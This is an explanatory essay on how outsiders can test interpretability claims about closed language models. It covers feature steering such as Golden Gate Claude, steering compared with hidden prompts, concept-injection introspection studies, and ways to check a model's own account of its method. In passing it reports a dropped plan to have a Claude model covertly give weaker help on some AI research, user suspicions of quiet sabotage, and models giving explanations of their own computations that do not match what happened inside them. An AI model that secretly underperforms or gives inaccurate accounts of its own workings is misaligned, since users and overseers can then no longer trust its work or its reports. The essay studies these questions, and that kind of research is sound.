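The demo was good evidence that Anthropic could change a model's behavior in a specific way. The researchers had labeled the feature by looking at the text that activated it, and the label correctly predicted the effect of amplifying it. But the company chose which of its millions of features to show, so one success is weak evidence about the rest.

The demo was also weak evidence that the feature represents the bridge when the model runs normally. The researchers had other evidence for this, but users of the demo couldn't check it. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other landmarks and similar bridges. The feature also responded strongly to the first sentence of Wikipedia's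 article on the bridge in several languages. Features for two other San Francisco sights, Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, were close to it inside the model.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the label fits only the feature's strongest activations. By Anthropic's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge in the median case where the feature is active, so the name is like calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues point out that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. That is a reasonable defense of the label, but the model may still use the weaker activations for something else.

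Turning a feature down is a better test of what it normally does. Another feature was active on many kinds of programming error. When Templeton and colleagues pushed it far below zero, the model was given a short program with a bug and predicted the output of the correct program. This suggests that the model normally uses the feature to detect bugs. With a control for the bridge feature, which Golden Gate Claude did not have, a tester could set the feature to zero and see whether the model gets worse at questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but not about the Brooklyn Bridge.

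### A harder test with 29 features

Five months later, Anthropic tested steering more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using 29 features related to social bias and politics to steer Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths from −20 to 20. The researchers first measured how much ability the model lost, using multiple-choice exams on general knowledge and questions about biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

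Within the range, some features had the effects you would expect from their labels. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the same change to a feature for left-wing ideologies lowered that choice by 47%. Raising a feature for balanced perspectives from 0 to 5 reduced a measure of age bias by 17%.

Other effects were harder to predict. A feature labeled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although discussions of age bias don't necessarily activate it. The anti-abortion feature increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. The researchers concluded that the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably show what amplifying the feature will do.

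This was a more demanding test than the demo because the researchers also measured unintended effects. Someone who asked Golden Gate Claude for a recipe would notice the mentions of the bridge, but not a small change in the model's political answers. However, the study covered only 29 features out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because they came from ten replies per question.

### Steering or a hidden prompt

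Anthropic said it did not use a system prompt or fine-tuning to create Golden Gate Claude. Users had to take the company's word for it, because either method could also produce a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can put a model in exactly the same internal state as steering does. Each prompt produces one particular state, and the number of possible prompts is limited, so prompts can reach only some of the states in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector almost always moves the model to a state that no prompt can reach.

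The theorem doesn't help someone who sees only text, because different internal states can lead to similar replies. Mishra and colleagues saw this in a small Llama model. When they filled the prompt with examples of steered replies, the unsteered model began to behave like the steered one, but its internal activity moved further from the steered state. They also discuss an opposing view, that steering and examples both shift the model's beliefs about which concept is relevant. That view could describe the behavior well even though the internal states differ.

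An outsider therefore has to look for signs of steering in the replies. One sign is how the bridge appears in unrelated tasks. A model instructed to mention the bridge could add a sentence about it to a pretzel recipe, whereas Golden Gate Claude confused the bridge with the pretzels. A later experiment made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fixate on the Eiffel Tower, once by steering and once with a system prompt. The prompted version seemed to mention the tower only to satisfy the instruction. But a more elaborate prompt could tell the model to confuse the bridge with whatever it is describing, and fine-tuning on confused recipes could teach it to do the same.

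A second sign is that the model tries to correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered open models with features unrelated to the question. Asked how to calculate probabilities while a "body positions" feature was amplified, Llama 3.3 70B started to explain standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of replies, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

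Off-topic text alone can cause a restart, so a restart is not a clear sign of steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered Llama the beginnings of these off-topic replies as prefills, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison (2% to 3%). After restarting, the unsteered model corrected itself successfully about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering.

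Repeatedly failing to stay on topic is therefore better evidence of steering than trying to return to it. Golden Gate Claude kept going off topic throughout riceissa's game. But a model could also be following a hidden prompt to apologize for mentioning the bridge and then mention it again.

A third sign is a graded response to strength. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) argues that a developer can turn a feature up by any amount, while a prompt tends to force a choice between having a behavior and not having it. The appendix to Anthropic's study suggests that the contrast is less sharp. Durmus and colleagues (2024) told the unsteered model to adopt one of five positions on abortion, then measured its answers on abortion and on immigration:

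| Position in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.1% | 40.9% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.5% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.1% | 48.5% |

The prompts produced intermediate results, although the strongest wording did not have the strongest effect. They also changed the model's answers about immigration, so neither intermediate results nor unintended effects are a sign of steering. A company could make the scale smoother by adding the hidden prompt to only some of its replies. In any case, users of Golden Gate Claude could not adjust the strength, so they could not check for gradation.

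The last sign, and probably the hardest to fake, is a loss of ability at high strength. Durmus and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about a nurse while they steered it with the "gender bias awareness" feature. At strength 5, it completed the sentence and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it produced a rambling passage about elementary school teachers instead of doing the task. With too much steering, the Eiffel Tower version of Llama just repeated the letter "E". A company could prompt a model to write nonsense, but to copy the results for the 29 features, the prompt would also have to lower the model's exam scores by the right amount at each strength. Observing this sign also requires a range of strengths.

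With only one steering strength available, the replies could hardly change anyone's mind about which method Anthropic had used. Suppose a user was 95% confident that Anthropic had described its method truthfully, and thought confused recipes were three times as likely under steering as under a hidden prompt or fine-tuning. Seeing a confused recipe would raise the odds from 19:1 to 57:1 and the user's confidence to about 98%, most of which would come from trusting the company.

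### Steered models that people can inspect

Outsiders can check claims about an open model themselves. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the model, the feature and the texts that activate it most strongly are all public. Anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the model with and without steering and confirm that no prompt is causing the behavior.

The experiment also showed that steering is hard to get right. It worked best at about twice the feature's highest activity on ordinary text, and above about four times it almost always produced gibberish. It's unclear why Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote coherently at ten times. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combined mentioning the tower, following instructions and writing fluently, the steered Llama scored 0.44, while the same model with a simple system prompt scored 1.67. A company that only wanted an entertaining chatbot could have made one more easily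 with a prompt, so a hidden prompt was a realistic rival explanation for Golden Gate Claude, though the clumsiness of some of its replies fits steering better.

Goodfire offered a demo interface and an API that let people steer open models without running them on their own hardware, but both are deprecated, according to a February 2026 notice on its website. The company has released its sparse autoencoders for two Llama models, so researchers can still steer those models themselves. The website Neuronpedia has also let visitors amplify features in open models.

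No company currently appears to offer the public a closed model that it labels as steered. Anthropic came close to using steering without telling the users affected. In June 2026, it announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with some work on advanced AI, and that users would not see when this happened (Willison, 2026). The methods could include changing the prompt, steering and light fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

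After widespread criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and replaced it with a visible switch to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*. For Fable 5.2, it instead limited some AI research skills during training, as Breunig (2026) notes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. Some users still accuse Claude of quietly sabotaging their projects. They can't tell from poor replies alone whether the cause is steering, a changed prompt, training or an ordinary mistake, for the same reasons that users of Golden Gate Claude couldn't identify its mechanism.

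### What a useful release would contain

A company that wanted outsiders to learn more from a steered model could start by letting them adjust the steering strength. The scale should include zero and negative values, so that they could suppress a feature as well as amplify it. They could then measure how the intended behavior, unrelated answers and exam scores change together, and check whether suppressing the bridge feature affects only questions about the bridge.

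The release should also include random features, amplified by a comparable amount. Any strong disturbance might make a model ramble or correct itself, so testers need this comparison to tell how much of the effect is specific to the chosen feature. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar control when they switched off 26 features associated with self-correction. This lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not lower it.

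Testers would need an unsteered version too, with the same system prompt and settings, because even an ordinary model may mention the bridge when someone asks about San Francisco. A version prompted to imitate the steering would also help. If testers could not tell the steered and prompted versions apart when the company hid which was which, the replies would be no evidence for steering.

The company could also hide which label belongs to which steered version. Suppose testers received 20 steered versions and a shuffled list of their 20 labels, and tried to match them. Guessing would get one right on average, so 15 correct matches would be strong evidence that the labels predict behavior. A dishonest company could still imitate steering by writing a prompt for each label. This would be much harder if testers could choose any feature in the dictionary, set its strength and combine it with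 others, because the company would need a convincing imitation for every combination.

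## Asking the model how it did it

The easiest experiment on a closed model is to ask it how it reached an answer. In one case from Anthropic's 2025 study, the model's explanation was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The attribution graph for the same answer showed the two paths described earlier, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, and no carrying.

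Haiku's reply correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, but not how Haiku added them. An outsider who trusted the reply would have concluded that the model adds column by column, and would have rejected Anthropic's claim.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain and to calculate by different processes. It learned to explain sums by imitating the many explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make correct answers more likely, whatever internal steps that took. Neither process requires the explanation to match those steps.

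If this is right, the reply provides almost no evidence, because a model would describe carrying whichever way it adds. Suppose a tester is 60% confident in the two-path claim, and expects a description of carrying 90% of the time from a model with two paths and 95% of the time from one that adds by columns. A description of carrying then lowers the tester's confidence only to 59%. If the tester wrongly expected a two-path model to describe carrying just 10% of the time, the same reply would lower it to 14%.

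Newer models could also give the right description by repeating Anthropic's published findings. Those findings came out in March 2025, so text used to train models after that date may include descriptions of the two paths.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

To check a model's report about its internals, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey met this need by adding a pattern for a known concept to the model's activity. To get the pattern for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words.

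In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Requiring this order kept the model from working out the answer by reading its own reply.

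Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 did better than the other models tested, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms. None of the base models, which had no post-training, did better than chance.

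Three controls addressed simpler explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to anything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model did not say yes more often.
- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random patterns needed a higher strength to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.
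- The model might claim to detect a thought as an excuse to talk about the concept. When the prompt also let it discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

A positive report in this experiment is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is weak evidence against one. If half of the trials contain an injection and the model misses 80% of them, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

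Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model how it did something. The model had to say what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but a prefill made it answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity on the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. So its answer about what it had intended depended on its internal activity.

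### Replications on open models

Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, but several groups have tried them on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large ones. Counting only coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of the injections at the best layer and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither produced a false alarm in its control trials, 30 for one model and 50 for the other. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and about three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

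Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this to the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

Their controls also showed a tendency to agree. At many layers, the steered models said yes as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either of these, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect.

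*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that left the model's internal activity alone and instead used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both matched Claude's pattern on the original task, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Their reports may therefore be a response to anything unusual, whether in the prompt or in their internal activity.

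Smaller models did worse. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing. Yet in two of the models, a simple probe of the same activity detected the change 75% and 95.8% of the time, so the information was present but their answers did not reflect it.

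Post-training may be part of the reason. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to an injection and suppress other features that would otherwise lead the model to say no. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity behind the model's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They hypothesize that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, some denials reflect that training rather than an inability to detect the injection.

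The wording of the prompt can greatly change what a model reports about its own workings. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, but it rose to 39.9% when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier activity. Without an injection, it stayed below 1%. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. An outsider who gets a "no" from a closed model therefore can't tell whether a different prompt would have produced a "yes".

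In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tested an easy version of the task. They had OLMo 3 32B read nine sentences, disturbed its internal processing of one, and asked it which one. At the best setting it was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a probe could already find the sentence 98.3% of the time very early in training, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% of the time when the weights were random. The disturbance leaves an easily read trace, so success doesn't require any general ability to inspect a computation.

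All these experiments concern strong, artificial disturbances. A model that can report something odd about sentence 4 may still be unable to describe the normal steps it used to add 36 and 59.

### When a self-report is evidence

A self-report is evidence about an internal state only if a different state, with everything else the same, would have led to a different report. Lindsey calls this causal dependence "grounding" and adds that the state must not influence the report through text the model has already written, since anyone could read that text and draw the same conclusion.

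A model's report about itself can be accurate without being grounded in its internal state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could correctly say whether its temperature setting was high or low after writing a sentence. But its answer followed the style of the sentence, and a different model that read the same text did just as well. Training a model to give accurate reports doesn't guarantee grounding either. According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning produced reports that didn't depend on the signal they were supposed to describe, and the researchers had to intervene on the signal during training to fix this.

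An outsider can't run the necessary experiment through an ordinary API. It requires changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same, and an outsider can change only the text. If the model's description of its method changes after a new prompt, the new wording alone may have caused the change.

Fine-tuning through an API can partly test whether a model's reports depend on its internals, because it changes the model's parameters. Lindsey cites a study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for attributes such as price. The model could then state those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. This is evidence that its reports depended on something the training had changed. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model may have stored a fact about itself, which it could recall without monitoring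 any particular decision.

Asking can still be a good way to generate hypotheses. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at four published cases, including rhyme planning, in which a tool for reading a model's activity had suggested the cause of a behavior. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone. A tester can collect such guesses from any model and test them as rival mechanisms.

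### Checking a stated method against the errors

An outsider can also check whether a model's description of its method predicts what the model does, and whether it predicts this better than another model's description of that method. If the model has special access to its own workings, its description should predict its behavior better.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test like this on 18 open and closed models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

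gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it closes 9 points of the 30-point gap to perfect accuracy, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the Claude 4.5 models, the gain fell only from 30.2% to 28.0%, so most of it came from having any plausible explanation. Across the five model families, a model's own explanations gave a larger gain than the replacements, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Some of this advantage could come from written reasoning that only the model had seen, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

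Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behavior. They trained two small open models on data about their own behavior or each other's to predict whether changing a prompt would change that behavior. Each model was as good at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself. They note that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage in a narrower setting, where researchers had planted a hint in the prompt. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed.

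None of these studies looked at mistakes in arithmetic, where a tester could run the comparison as follows:

1. Turn off hidden reasoning, collect the closed model's answers to several thousand sums, and set half of them aside.
2. Show the other half to the closed model and ask it to describe how it adds. Show the same half to another company's model and ask it to describe how the closed model adds.
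3. Have a third model use each description to predict the closed model's wrong answers in the half set aside.

Suppose there are 200 wrong answers to predict. The closed model's own description correctly predicts 50 that the other description misses, and the other description correctly predicts 20 that the model's own misses. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so the model probably has information about its mistakes that the examples didn't reveal.

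A tie seems more likely, because both models may just describe the method taught in schools. We can still check that description against the closed model's errors. A model that adds by columns and only makes mistakes with carrying should never answer 76 for 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. If the closed model often makes mistakes like this, its description is wrong or incomplete.

Even if the closed model's own description clearly outperformed the alternatives, that would not show that the model had observed its own steps. The model might have learned about its typical mistakes during training, for example from published tests of earlier models in the same family.
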